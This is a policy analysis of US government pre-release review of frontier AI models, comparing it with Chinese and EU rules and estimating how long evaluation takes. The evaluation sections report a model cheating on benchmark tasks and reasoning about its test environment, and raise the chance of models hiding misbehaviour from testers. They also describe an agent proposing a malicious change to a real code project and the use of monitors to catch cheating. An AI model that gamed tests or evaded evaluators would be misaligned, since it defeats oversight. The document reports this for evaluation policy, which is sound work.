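Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of cyber capability and a voluntary framework for developers. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as covered frontier models, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the government's cybersecurity agency. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to see its own result. The test covers only cyber capability, so the order would not cover a model with dangerous biological capabilities but mediocre hacking ability.

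Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered. It can then give the government access to the model and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that will receive it early. The government's access lasts for up to 30 days before the planned release "to other trusted partners". The period therefore ends when the first partners get the model. The order sets no limit on the time between that release and the public one, so the public may have to wait much longer.

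A merger review clock starts when the companies file, and officials must decide before it runs out. Under the order, the 30 days are counted back from an end date the developer chooses, and officials have no decision to make. The order sets no standard that a model must meet and attaches no consequence to the end of the 30 days. As far as the order is concerned, a developer may release its model even if officials object.

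Under its final clause, Section 3 cannot be read to authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials keep whatever powers they have under other laws. A later clause bars anyone from enforcing the order against the government in court, so a developer whose secrets leaked during a review would need some other legal basis to sue.

Suppose Corvane, a fictional developer, plans to give its new model to a group of banks on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 5 April. The government's 30 days would begin on 30 January. Training overruns, so Corvane hands the model over on 12 February, which leaves officials 17 days. On 26 February they find that the model can break into a widely used payment system, and they ask Corvane to wait.

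If Corvane refuses, the order imposes no penalty. If it agrees, it can't tell how long the delay will last, because the 30-day limit applies to the government's access, not to any delay the developer accepts. Corvane could also give the banks the model on time, retrain it in March, and publicly release a version that no official has tested. Merger officials rarely face this problem, since the buyer can't swap the target for a different company once the deal is cleared.

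### The letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later the bureau sent a letter requiring the company to obtain export licences before giving foreign nationals access to either model. Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply, according to *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), a court brief by the non-profit group Protect Democracy. The brief cites a complaint that the company Legion LegalTech filed against the government on 23 June, so the figure comes from the government's opponents in court.

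The letter relied on export-control law, under which giving controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export, even inside the United States. A company with millions of users cannot realistically apply for a licence for each foreign user, so the requirement amounted to a ban.

The letter set no end date for the requirement. If Anthropic had sought licences, the government's 90-day timetable for export applications would presumably have applied, and the models would have stayed barred if officials missed it. On 26 June the bureau allowed an undisclosed group of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. As Protect Democracy points out, nobody has published the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, so other developers could learn little from the episode about how to avoid a similar letter.

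Protect Democracy argues that the executive branch has taken control of model releases without any apparent authority from Congress, and that the bureau had never used export controls for a comparable purpose. It is also unclear what Anthropic would have exported, since someone who uses a model through a website receives its answers but not its weights. A similar objection applies to the bureau's power over rented computing capacity.

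A developer would have trouble getting a court to settle these questions. Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 export-control statute from the law that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. That leaves developers mainly with constitutional claims and claims that an agency exceeded its powers. A developer that depends on the bureau's goodwill for its next launch may also prefer not to sue.

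The government held that the bureau did not need an interagency review before sending the letter. That seems right under the executive order on export licensing, because its timetable for consulting other departments applies to licence applications, not to a letter that creates the need for one. But it is odd that the bureau could then take a model away from users worldwide on its own, when it normally consults three other departments before allowing a difficult chip export.

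There is still a good case for some emergency power. If officials discovered after a launch that a model could shut down hospitals, few people would want them to consult for 30 days before acting. The Center for American Progress, one of the administration's sharper critics, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to make any such power temporary, require officials to disclose its use, and let the developer challenge it in court.

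### GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, the day the bureau partly relaxed the Mythos controls. The company had shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand. At their request, it began with a preview for a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Sam Altman, the chief executive, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI was working with the government to make GPT-5.6 generally available as fast as it could. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had told the company it could go ahead.

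GPT-5.6 spent at least 12 days in the stage between partner release and public release, for which the order sets no limit. The 30-day figure for early access, which attracted most of the attention in June, did not apply to this delay. A company that had allowed 30 days for early access and then set a public launch date could still have missed that date.

There is even less public evidence about the review of OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the highest level of cyber risk in its own safety policy. It confirmed on 1 September that the model had reached that level, and two days later it began releasing Astra to a limited set of organisations, with paying users to follow. The 27 days between the first announcement and the release would fit within a 30-day government review, but the work that OpenAI's own policy required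 could equally explain them.

The effect of government review will often be hard to measure. Developers of the most dangerous models have their own reasons to delay them, so a late launch is poor evidence that officials caused the delay. Altman's statement about GPT-5.6 is unusually good evidence because he named both the cause and the original plan.

### What the framework reportedly contains

*White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) described weeks of uncertainty in July about how the review would work, what counted as a frontier model and whether taking part was truly voluntary. On 3 August, the White House announced that it had met its deadline. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and officials were talking to many more companies.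 The White House would not describe the framework's contents.

Some details came out after a meeting with companies the next day. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing several people briefed on the meetings, reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks. Neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" has a clear definition. If this account is correct, the framework is broader than the order because a national security risk need not involve hacking, but also narrower because it leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download.

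Leaving out open models is hard to justify on security grounds alone, because a company can switch off a closed model, as Anthropic did, but can't recall an open one. The likelier reasons are practical. Many open models come from China, and their developers are very unlikely to send them to the NSA. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) describes separate tools that officials have considered for Chinese models, including trade restrictions. Open models also have influential American supporters. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and an advocate of open models, met the president and the commerce secretary in the week before the meeting, and that Nvidia staff attended it. This shows that Nvidia had access to officials, but not that it secured the exemption. The exclusion may not last, since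 The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported a day later that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models.

During the 30 days, the model would stay in a high-security environment that logged everyone who used it. Axios also reports that "employees" would have limited access, but doesn't make clear whose. Protect Democracy takes this to mean the developer's staff. If so, a developer that agreed to the review would have to stop much of its own work on the model for a month, including fixing whatever officials found. If Axios meant government employees, the rule would be an ordinary protection against leaks.

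Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review, with no single office in charge. This could bring in more expertise, but it leaves no official clearly responsible for finishing on time. CFIUS also involves many departments, but it has a chair and statutory deadlines.

At the meeting, officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they planned to release. Testing a near-final model avoids most of the problem in the Corvane example. But it also means the review happens when a delay harms the developer most, because customers are waiting and little time is left to retrain.

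Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that only a select group of companies would learn the details. The others can't tell whether to follow Mondaq's *New AI Executive Order Calls For Frontier Model Security*, which suggested in June that developers consider allowing up to 30 days in their release schedules for government access. In October, Conner listed as another open question whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments, some of which run their own tests.

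### The lawsuit over the framework

The White House has defended the secrecy on national security grounds and said the document is still changing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told The Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the tests but none to hide how the programme works. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, also criticised the decision not to publish the document. A coalition from the left and right asked for the text in September, according to Stan.

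Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. The act normally gives an agency 20 working days to respond, and a requester who hears nothing may go to court. The Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would need longer because of limited resources. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the group sued that office, another White House office and two departments on 1 September. The group asked for the records by the end of the month, arguing that companies were already releasing models under rules that outsiders could not examine in time.

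The two sides reached an agreement in September, and the group narrowed its request. But on 30 October the government refused to release anything, and The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirms the refusal. The fullest account is Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an unsigned summary of the government's letter and its index of withheld records. The government found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld them all.

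The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government withheld it partly under a national security exemption that covers only properly classified information. That is hard to reconcile with a White House official's statement to Axios in August that the government did not have to broadcast things merely because they were unclassified. Protect Democracy had also noted that the order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, and that officials had shown the framework to companies.

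The official may have been speaking imprecisely, or officials may have classified the document later, which the rules allow under stricter conditions. A judge can read the document in private to decide whether the exemption applies. Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the government's grounds by early November. The administration's most recent announcement, on 3 December, concerned a separate voluntary accord on companies' internal controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

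Of the 30 records in the index, 28 are emails or letters to AI developers, dated from 25 June to 17 September, that identify trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before its release. The earliest predates the framework by five weeks, so officials were running part of the process before they had finished writing the rules for it. That message came a day before the GPT-5.6 preview and the partial return of Mythos 5, and the latest came two weeks after Astra's release began. The summary doesn't name the models or the developers, so these dates can't show which launch each message concerned.

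The government explained that the partners' names came from confidential customer lists the developers had submitted. It therefore seems that developers proposed customers and officials approved them. The order describes the selection of partners as a collaboration. Approving a customer list can be a collaboration, but the process also resembles how export officials vet chip buyers.

The remaining record is a draft executive order from 24 May, with discussion between White House officials and government lawyers about legal authority. The government pointed to this draft when the group asked for records on the framework's legal basis. The government may have other legal advice that fell outside the request or the search, but it identified none.

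### Licensing or cooperation

The order does not create a licensing system, meaning one that forbids an activity until an official permits it and punishes anyone who goes ahead without permission. The White House fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, presents the framework as a partnership with industry and says the administration is not picking winners and losers.

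Critics reply that developers will treat a request as an order if the government can punish them for refusing. They point to the letter to Anthropic and to OpenAI's decision two weeks later to hold back GPT-5.6. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that the government's role in choosing partners could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was already in such a conflict. The Defense Department had labelled it a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, and Anthropic had sued.

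This shows that the government could punish a developer and that developers have reason to worry about it, but not that the June letter was a punishment. To show that, critics would need evidence that Anthropic had refused a request, or that officials would have treated an equally capable model from a friendlier company more gently. GPT-5.6 is a rough comparison, since OpenAI faced a request and a limited launch, while Anthropic faced a letter and a shutdown. But OpenAI had shown officials its plans in advance and had just seen what happened to Anthropic, and the two companies' models may have had different capabilities.

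The case for a confidential and voluntary process is stronger than its critics acknowledge. Developers are unlikely to hand over unreleased models and customer lists if competitors might see them. Officials who know how foreign hackers work can find problems that a developer would miss, but they can't publish how they found them. The government also had a process running within weeks, whereas a statute might have taken years. Mondaq notes that the process continues an earlier practice, since in 2023 the Biden White House obtained voluntary promises from developers to test their systems before release.

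These arguments support secrecy about the models, the tests and probably the threshold, but not about the rules on notice and appeals, which the Atlantic Council wants published. A foreign hacker would learn nothing useful from those rules. Publishing them, along with the names of the trusted partners, would also make favouritism easier to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration secretly giving early access to a new model to its own party's national committee but not the other party's. Nobody has alleged that this happened, but outsiders could not tell if the list of partners were secret.

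"Licensing in practice" seems a fair description of the public launch of GPT-5.6, because the company wanted to go ahead but waited for the government's consent. As a description of the whole system, it is plausible but unproven. The best evidence against it would be a developer that declined the review, released a covered model and suffered no consequences. Outsiders could not recognise such a case, because the government does not publish which models are covered.

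In some respects a developer would be better off with a formal licence. An applicant for an ordinary licence can usually read the standard, knows how long officials have to decide, and receives a written decision that it can appeal. A developer in the voluntary process keeps the legal right to refuse, which is of little use if it doesn't dare to refuse, and gets none of these protections if it agrees.

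### China and the European Union

In practice, China requires approval before a company offers a generative AI service to the public there, although the written rules appear less strict. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, cover public services in China but not research or internal business use. If a service can influence public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Under the filing rules, the provider has ten working days after starting the service to file, and the agency then has 30 working days from receiving complete documents to register the algorithm or explain a refusal.

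Those rules describe a registration after launch that takes about six weeks. The authorities also developed a second, more demanding filing for generative AI services. A provider submits it to the provincial office, which checks it and passes it to the national agency. This process has to finish before the public launch, but no published time limit covers all of it.

The standard for passing is comparatively public. A technical document from 2024, which a national standard has since replaced, listed 31 kinds of risk, from threats to state power to breaches of privacy. It required providers to prepare at least 2,000 test questions. The model had to refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should not answer and no more than 5 per cent of the questions it should answer. A Chinese developer could therefore practise much of its review in advance, which an American developer facing a classified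 cyber test cannot do.

The results are less predictable than the percentages suggest. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that its model had failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear. The company consulted its peers, adjusted the model and passed on the second attempt, but the process took months. Baidu, a large Chinese technology company, unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 and opened it to the general public more than five months later, on 31 August. Part of that wait came before the measures took effect, so it doesn't show how long the filing took. The agency had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, so companies can pass in large numbers. The official lists don't show how many companies gave up.

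The European Union does not require prior approval for any general-purpose model, though developers must report those above the AI Act's compute threshold to the Commission. The Commission's powers apply mostly after release. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model or withdraw it.

| Process | Trigger | Time limit | If officials have not decided |
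|---|---|---|---|
| US early access, Executive Order 14409 | NSA finding of high cyber capability, if the developer takes part | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | The order does not bar release |
| US export-control letter | Individual notice from the Commerce Department | None in the letter to Anthropic | Access stays barred without a licence |
| China, algorithm filing | Public service that can influence opinion or mobilise people | 30 working days from complete documents | Undetermined |
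| China, generative AI filing | Public service that can influence opinion or mobilise people | None published; reportedly takes months | Service may not launch to the public |
| EU AI Act | Release of a general-purpose model in the EU | None, because no approval is needed | Developer may release |

Of the three, the European system gives developers the most predictable launch date and officials the weakest guarantee of seeing a dangerous model before the public does. The duty to notify partly makes up for this weakness, since it can arise during training, months before a launch. The Commission could use that time to ask questions, but it cannot make the developer delay the launch until they are answered.

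## How much time it takes to test a frontier model

Whether 14, 30 or 90 days is enough to examine a new model depends on the work involved, which several evaluators have described.

### From access to retesting

Testers first need secure access to the model. If it is unreleased, they have to set up access controls and sort out any unfamiliar behaviour in the developer's interface, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR's staff then fit the model to a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and passes it the results, and try it on a small practice set of tasks.

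This practice stage matters because a poor scaffold can make a capable model look weak. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, could handle tasks less than half as long with OpenAI's scaffold as with METR's, although the two sets of tasks were not identical.

In the main test, METR runs each task six times, because a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. The roughly 1,000 runs could finish in a day, but the equipment often breaks or a task needs fixing, and the testers have to restart. Software and staff then check transcripts of the runs for cheating. The process typically takes at least one to two weeks. It measures only the model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is measured in hours of skilled human work.

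A safety review also has to test the safeguards. Testers look for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. According to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, developers give CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, versions of their models with reduced safeguards. Officials can use these to measure what a model could do if someone got past its protections.

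The testers then write up their findings. If they have found a serious problem, the developer fixes it and someone tests the model again. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI repeated jailbreaks from earlier rounds and then ran new automated attacks, since a fix for one jailbreak may leave others open. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release over "several weeks" while it strengthened and tested the protections. Fixing and retesting alone could therefore take most of a 30-day window.

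### Two weeks in November 2025

METR published a dated record of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It received an early version of the model on 4 November and a different one on 7 November. OpenAI told METR on 11 November that the second version was final. On 12 November it warned that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR collected its main results after this warning and sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later, on 14 November.

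The earlier work still saved time. METR's staff had read failed runs from the first version and found tasks that were broken or badly specified, so they could check how much those tasks affected the final estimate.

METR concluded that the model was a low-risk improvement on GPT-5. Its time horizon was about 2 hours 42 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. Two weeks were enough partly because the model was so similar to GPT-5. METR also limited what it tested, and did not assess, for example, whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon or how persuasive it was. It relied on OpenAI's unverified assurances that training had not suppressed relevant capabilities or put direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning.

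### How long evaluators have had

Government testers have often had less time than METR. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists how long testers had access to models, using sources that include system cards, the safety documents developers publish with their models. In the table, AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute, and Apollo Research is another outside evaluator.

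| Model | Evaluator | Time with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week, with at least 2–3 days of deliberate attacks |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |

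AISI began testing Opus 4.5 on 13 November 2025. If the eight days of testing were calendar days, they ended on a Thursday, and Anthropic launched the model the following Monday. The company could have acted on problems that AISI reported during testing, but it would then have had only one working day to deal with anything found at the end.

Experienced testers can do a lot in a few days if they already have the tools. AISI had tested earlier Claude models, and CAISI had run more than 40 model evaluations by the time it signed new agreements with developers in 2026. But AISI's three working days with Opus 4.6 are well short of the one to two weeks METR needs for a single type of measurement, so AISI must have either prepared most of its work in advance or tested less.

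Evaluators do not test every model. METR has limited capacity and lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models it has not measured. In September 2026 Anthropic reportedly released Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI early access. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time the company had left AISI out of pre-release testing.

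The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI suggests a longer period, giving "at least 20 business days" as an example that suits most risks and methods. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, listed online under the Future of Life Institute's name, asks developers of the most advanced models to give testers enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. It says outside evaluators should get adequate time on the same basis.

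The 20 days are guidance rather than a fixed minimum. A developer can skip outside evaluation if its new model is at least as safe as an earlier one that met the Code's conditions, or if it searches early but cannot find qualified evaluators. It can also comply with the AI Act without following the Code, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

None of the evaluations in the table lasted 20 working days. A 30-day window contains 20 to 22 weekdays, so an evaluation lasting 20 working days would leave at most two for fixes.

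METR did have four weeks for a different kind of assessment. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) studied the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start operating without permission. The assessment window closed on 16 March, but METR published the report on 19 May, after the companies had approved which private information it could disclose. A confidential report to officials could be much quicker, since nobody would have to clear it for publication.

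### The work in hours

Suppose an evaluator runs each of 200 tasks five times, and each run takes 8 hours. With 100 runs in parallel, the 8,000 hours of runs finish in 80 hours, or less than four days. Reading the 1,000 transcripts takes much longer. At 30 minutes each, that is 500 staff hours, or two and a half weeks for five people working 40 hours a week.

If arranging access and doing practice runs takes a week, and writing up the results takes another, the evaluation lasts about five weeks. A 14-day window would end before the staff had read half the transcripts, and a 30-day window before they had finished the write-up. A 90-day window would leave time for two weeks of fixes and a second round of tests.

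Automated scanning would greatly reduce this estimate. METR used a GPT-5-based monitor to scan 385 of its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max runs for cheating. The monitor flagged 27, and staff judged that 14 of those were real cheating. If it flagged the same share of 1,000 transcripts, or about 70, five people could read those in a day, and the whole evaluation would take less than three weeks.

The monitor had caught 95 per cent of the cheating METR knew about from other models. It might do much worse on new kinds of cheating, which are what testers of a new model most need to find. Missing a few cases can also distort the result. Counting those 14 runs as failures reduced the estimated time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes.

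AISI says it has released a tool that stops repeating a test once the estimate is precise enough. In this illustration, the saved computer time would hardly matter, but staff would have fewer transcripts to read.

A serious incident during testing can use up the time saved. In one of AISI's cyber tests, an agent proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. AISI stopped all related evaluations and reviewed 122 runs over the following "hours and days", using software and expert readers.

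### Why longer tasks need more time

METR warns that its time-horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and it has very few tasks that long. Models usually work several times faster than people, so a task that takes a person 16 hours may take a model only a few. Building the task takes longer, because METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks to measure how long they take. Each attempt at a 40-hour task would take someone a full working week. An evaluator therefore needs to have such tasks ready before a review begins.

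The shortage was obvious when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In its June report, METR (2026) estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding the runs with cheating gave an estimate of 71 hours, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the long tasks had no data left.

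METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still judged that the model was not far beyond its competitors, based on the long-term trend and on test scores OpenAI had shared. Another month with the same tasks would probably not have improved the measurement much, because the evaluators needed long tasks on which the model could not cheat.

Tasks with many steps also require more runs. AISI uses a cyber range, a simulated company network, in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. If a model has a 95 per cent chance of completing each step, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing the whole attack is 0.95³², or about 19 per cent. Five runs would all fail about a third of the time, and the testers might wrongly conclude that the model could not complete the attack. They would need 14 runs to reduce the chance of every run failing to below 5 per cent.

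A small improvement in the model can then make a large difference. With a 98 per cent chance of success at each step, it would complete the attack in about half its runs. The Decoder reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos became the first model to complete all of AISI's attack simulations. The institute now needs a harder simulation to find out how much more such models can do.

Evaluators also need more computer time as tasks get longer. If each run in the earlier illustration took 40 hours instead of 8, the 1,000 runs would take nearly 17 days with the same equipment. More computers would reduce the total time but could not shorten a single run, and if evaluators found a fault at the end, repeating the run would take another 40 hours.

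### The case against a long window

During a long review, competitors catch up. METR (2026) estimated in January that the time horizons of the best models had doubled every 89 days since 2024, although it later corrected an error in its measurements. At that rate, time horizons would double during a 90-day review and increase by about a quarter during a 30-day one. AISI estimated in February 2026 that cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months, and newer models have exceeded that trend. These figures describe progress across the industry. A developer may lose customers while officials examine its model, even though the model remains as useful in absolute terms.

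Arvind Krishna, the chief executive of IBM, wants reviews to take "a few days or a few weeks", according to Carvao's *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*. Companies that sell AI products have an interest in quick reviews, but quick reviews could also improve security, because a model that is good at finding software flaws can help banks and hospitals repair them before attackers get a similar model. Under Executive Order 14409, even the trusted partners may have to wait until the government's 30 days are over.

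Testing can begin before the final version exists, which partly answers this objection. METR started with an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and AISI did the same with Sonnet 4.5. The EU Code calls for developers to run lighter tests throughout development, which need not meet its standards for a full evaluation. In the five-week example, early access could remove the week of set-up from the final window.

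Evaluators still have to repeat the important tests on the model the developer intends to release, because its capabilities or safeguards may have changed. METR's experience in November 2025 also shows that a "final" version may have a bug. With early access and automated scanning, 30 days seems enough for a model that resembles its predecessor and has no serious problems, but too short for one that needs substantial fixes or has new capabilities that require new tests. Ninety days would allow for most fixes but might not be enough to build and calibrate a set of very long tasks.

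### Risks that appear only in use

If a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 conversations, evaluators who run 1,000 test conversations have about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing it. If the public had a million conversations a day with the model, it would happen about 100 times a day. Users may also connect the model to tools that the testers did not have, or discover a jailbreak after months of trying.

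A model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about the test environment. The model's bad behaviour was fairly easy to see, which somewhat reassured METR because it suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. METR might be more worried if a later model behaved much better, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. Checking for this requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which evaluators do not get in an ordinary pre-release test.

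Developers may also use a model internally well before they release it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes periodic assessments of a whole company as much more promising for finding risks from misaligned models than tests of a single model at release. METR later ran a second company-wide exercise from August to October 2026, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. But participation is voluntary, and any company could have withdrawn from the first exercise without the public knowing.

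CAISI's agreements with developers cover assessments both before and after release, according to NIST, its parent agency. The EU Code also expects developers to monitor their models once they are on the market. If this monitoring or a serious incident reveals a new risk, the developer should expand or fully repeat its assessment, however long ago the model passed its original tests.

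## Ways to prevent reviews from expiring without scrutiny

Even a good test achieves little if the review ends before officials decide what to do about the results. Legislatures and agencies have tried several ways to prevent this or limit the damage, mostly in fields other than AI.

### Electricity rates that took effect without a decision

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) supervises wholesale electricity rates in the United States. A utility that wants to change its rates files the new ones with FERC, and they normally take effect 60 days later unless the commission orders otherwise. FERC can suspend them for up to five more months while it holds a hearing, but only if a majority of commissioners agree. If one of the commission's five seats is empty, the vote can split two to two, and the new rates take effect without a decision.

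In a New England auction in February 2014, power producers sold promises to have capacity available three years later. Too few suppliers competed, so administrative rules set the price, and the region's yearly capacity cost rose from about $1.2 billion to about $3 billion. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Public Citizen, Inc. v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2016), two FERC commissioners wanted to examine the rates because of evidence that someone had exercised market power, while the other two would have approved them. In September, FERC's secretary announced that the rates had taken effect by operation of law.

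The consumer group Public Citizen and the state of Connecticut sued, but the court held that it had no power to hear the case because a deadlock was not an action by the commission and left no order to review. Courts can also review a failure to act, but only if the law required the agency to take a specific step, and the Federal Power Act did not require FERC to hold a hearing. The challengers could still file a complaint about the rates once they were in force, but they would then bear the burden of proof.

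The commissioners considered the case and published their reasons, and FERC separately investigated one utility's bidding and found it justified. But the consumers who had to pay the extra $1.8 billion had no decision they could appeal.

In 2018, Congress gave opponents of electricity rate changes a way to appeal when the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission fails to decide within its 60-day limit. If the 60 days expire because the commissioners are split two against two, or because too few are in office to vote, the failure to decide counts as an order accepting the rates. Each commissioner must then explain their views in writing for the record. An opponent can ask for a rehearing and, if the commission still cannot decide within 30 days, go to court.

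The first court test of the law concerned a 2021 rule change by PJM, which manages the electricity grid for about 50 million people in the eastern United States. The change narrowed a rule on minimum bids in PJM's capacity auctions, and it took effect after FERC's commissioners again split two to two. Troutman Energy Report's *Third Circuit Upholds FERC's Approval of PJM's Focused MOPR* (2023) reports that the rehearing requests were automatically denied on 29 November 2021. In *PJM Power Providers Group v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2023), the Third Circuit reviewed the deadlock as it would an ordinary FERC order, using the commissioners' statements as the reasons, and upheld the change.

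The opponents lost, but they got a hearing and written reasons. The new auction rule stayed in force during the appeal because an appeal does not suspend a FERC order. If anyone could download an AI model's weights, a ruling two years after its release would be almost useless. A ruling that late might still help a competitor harmed by a merger.

The 2018 law also applies only when a commission deadlocks or lacks a quorum. It doesn't cover a commission that has enough members to decide but runs out of time, which is the more likely problem at an understaffed AI testing centre. A similar law for AI reviews would have to cover every lapse, whatever the cause.

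Written statements would be easier to adopt than court review. If the responsible officials had to sign a short account of what they had examined by the deadline, outsiders could tell a deal that officials had found harmless from one that nobody had read. Companies would not have to wait any longer. Court review, by contrast, makes companies' position less certain, because a judge could overturn a clearance they had already relied on.

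### Complete filings and limited extensions

If the clock starts only when a filing is complete, a company can't use up the review period by leaving out documents. But officials can also use this rule to gain time. In the New England case, FERC asked for more information on 27 June 2014, 119 days after the filing. The reply arrived on 17 July, and the notice that the rates had taken effect came 61 days later, 200 days after the filing. The dates suggest that the 60-day limit ran from the reply.

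A deadline for checking whether a filing is complete, like the ten business days at CFIUS, would limit delays. Officials should also have to list everything missing at once, because the deadline helps little if they can keep sending new questions.

For a frontier model, a complete filing should include working access to a version close to the one the developer plans to release. In the hypothetical Corvane case, a late handover left officials only 17 days of the 30-day review period. If the period had started when they got access, they would have had all 30 days. Corvane would have had to postpone its launch, but it could have avoided that by finishing the model on time.

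Extensions need a limit too, as in EU merger law. A company can plan around a maximum wait, even one it dislikes. The limit also has to cover refiling, or companies and officials will refile to get more time, as they do at CFIUS.

Officials who extend a review should have to give written reasons. This takes little effort, and a legislature that read "no available staff" in thirty letters would learn of a staff shortage that average review times don't show. But extensions only help with a temporary surge in reviews or a slow test, not with a lasting shortage of staff.

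### Fees that pay for reviewers

The FDA pays for much of its drug review with fees from the companies that apply. In fiscal year 2026 the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million. Congress requires the FDA to spend the fees on drug review and lets it collect them only if its public funding stays above a set minimum, which keeps Congress from replacing taxpayers' money with the fees. The agency and the industry renegotiate the arrangement every five years, and the current version expires in September 2027.

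The FDA's fees and time targets were introduced together, so the faster reviews that followed can't be credited to either alone. The studies of rushed approvals also suggest that the speed had drawbacks. But the fees let the FDA hire people to meet its targets, which an agency with a deadline and no new money cannot do.

A filing fee doesn't automatically let an agency hire more staff as filings rise. Companies pay a fee when they notify US agencies of a merger, but Congress sets the agencies' budgets each year and counts the fees towards them. When the number of mergers more than doubled in 2021, the agencies could not simply hire twice as many investigators.

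If AI developers paid $2 million for each review of a frontier model, fees from 20 releases a year would raise $40 million, four times the recent annual budget of the Commerce Department's testing centre. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training could easily afford the fee, but a university or small open-source developer would need an exemption. The centre would still have to find people who can test such models and will accept a government salary.

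The greater risk is dependence on a few companies. Hundreds of drug makers pay fees to the FDA, but three or four AI developers might provide most of the testing centre's fees, which would give them a lot of influence if the fees were negotiable. Congress could reduce this influence by setting the fees by formula.

Fees can also keep some reviews going during a government shutdown. In past shutdowns, the FDA used fees it had already collected to continue reviewing applications, although it could not accept new ones that required a fee. Developers would find this more predictable than the CFIUS system, in which a shutdown stops all committee review deadlines.

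### The FTC's warning letters

In August 2021 the FTC said it could not keep up with the surge in merger filings. It began sending letters to some companies whose waiting periods were about to end, warning that its investigation was still open, that it might later find the merger unlawful, and that they would be completing the deal at their own risk.

The FTC's letters changed nothing in law, because the agency could already challenge a merger after the waiting period. Lawyers started advising clients to state in their merger contracts that such a letter did not entitle the buyer to abandon the deal. The FTC is not publicly known to have sued over a deal after sending one. Companies probably learned to treat the letters as a formality, though cautious lenders might not have.

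A company that received one of the letters at least knew that its merger had not passed a full review, which an expired waiting period alone would not have shown. The public would also have benefited if the FTC had published a list of recipients, which would have given a rough count of unfinished reviews.

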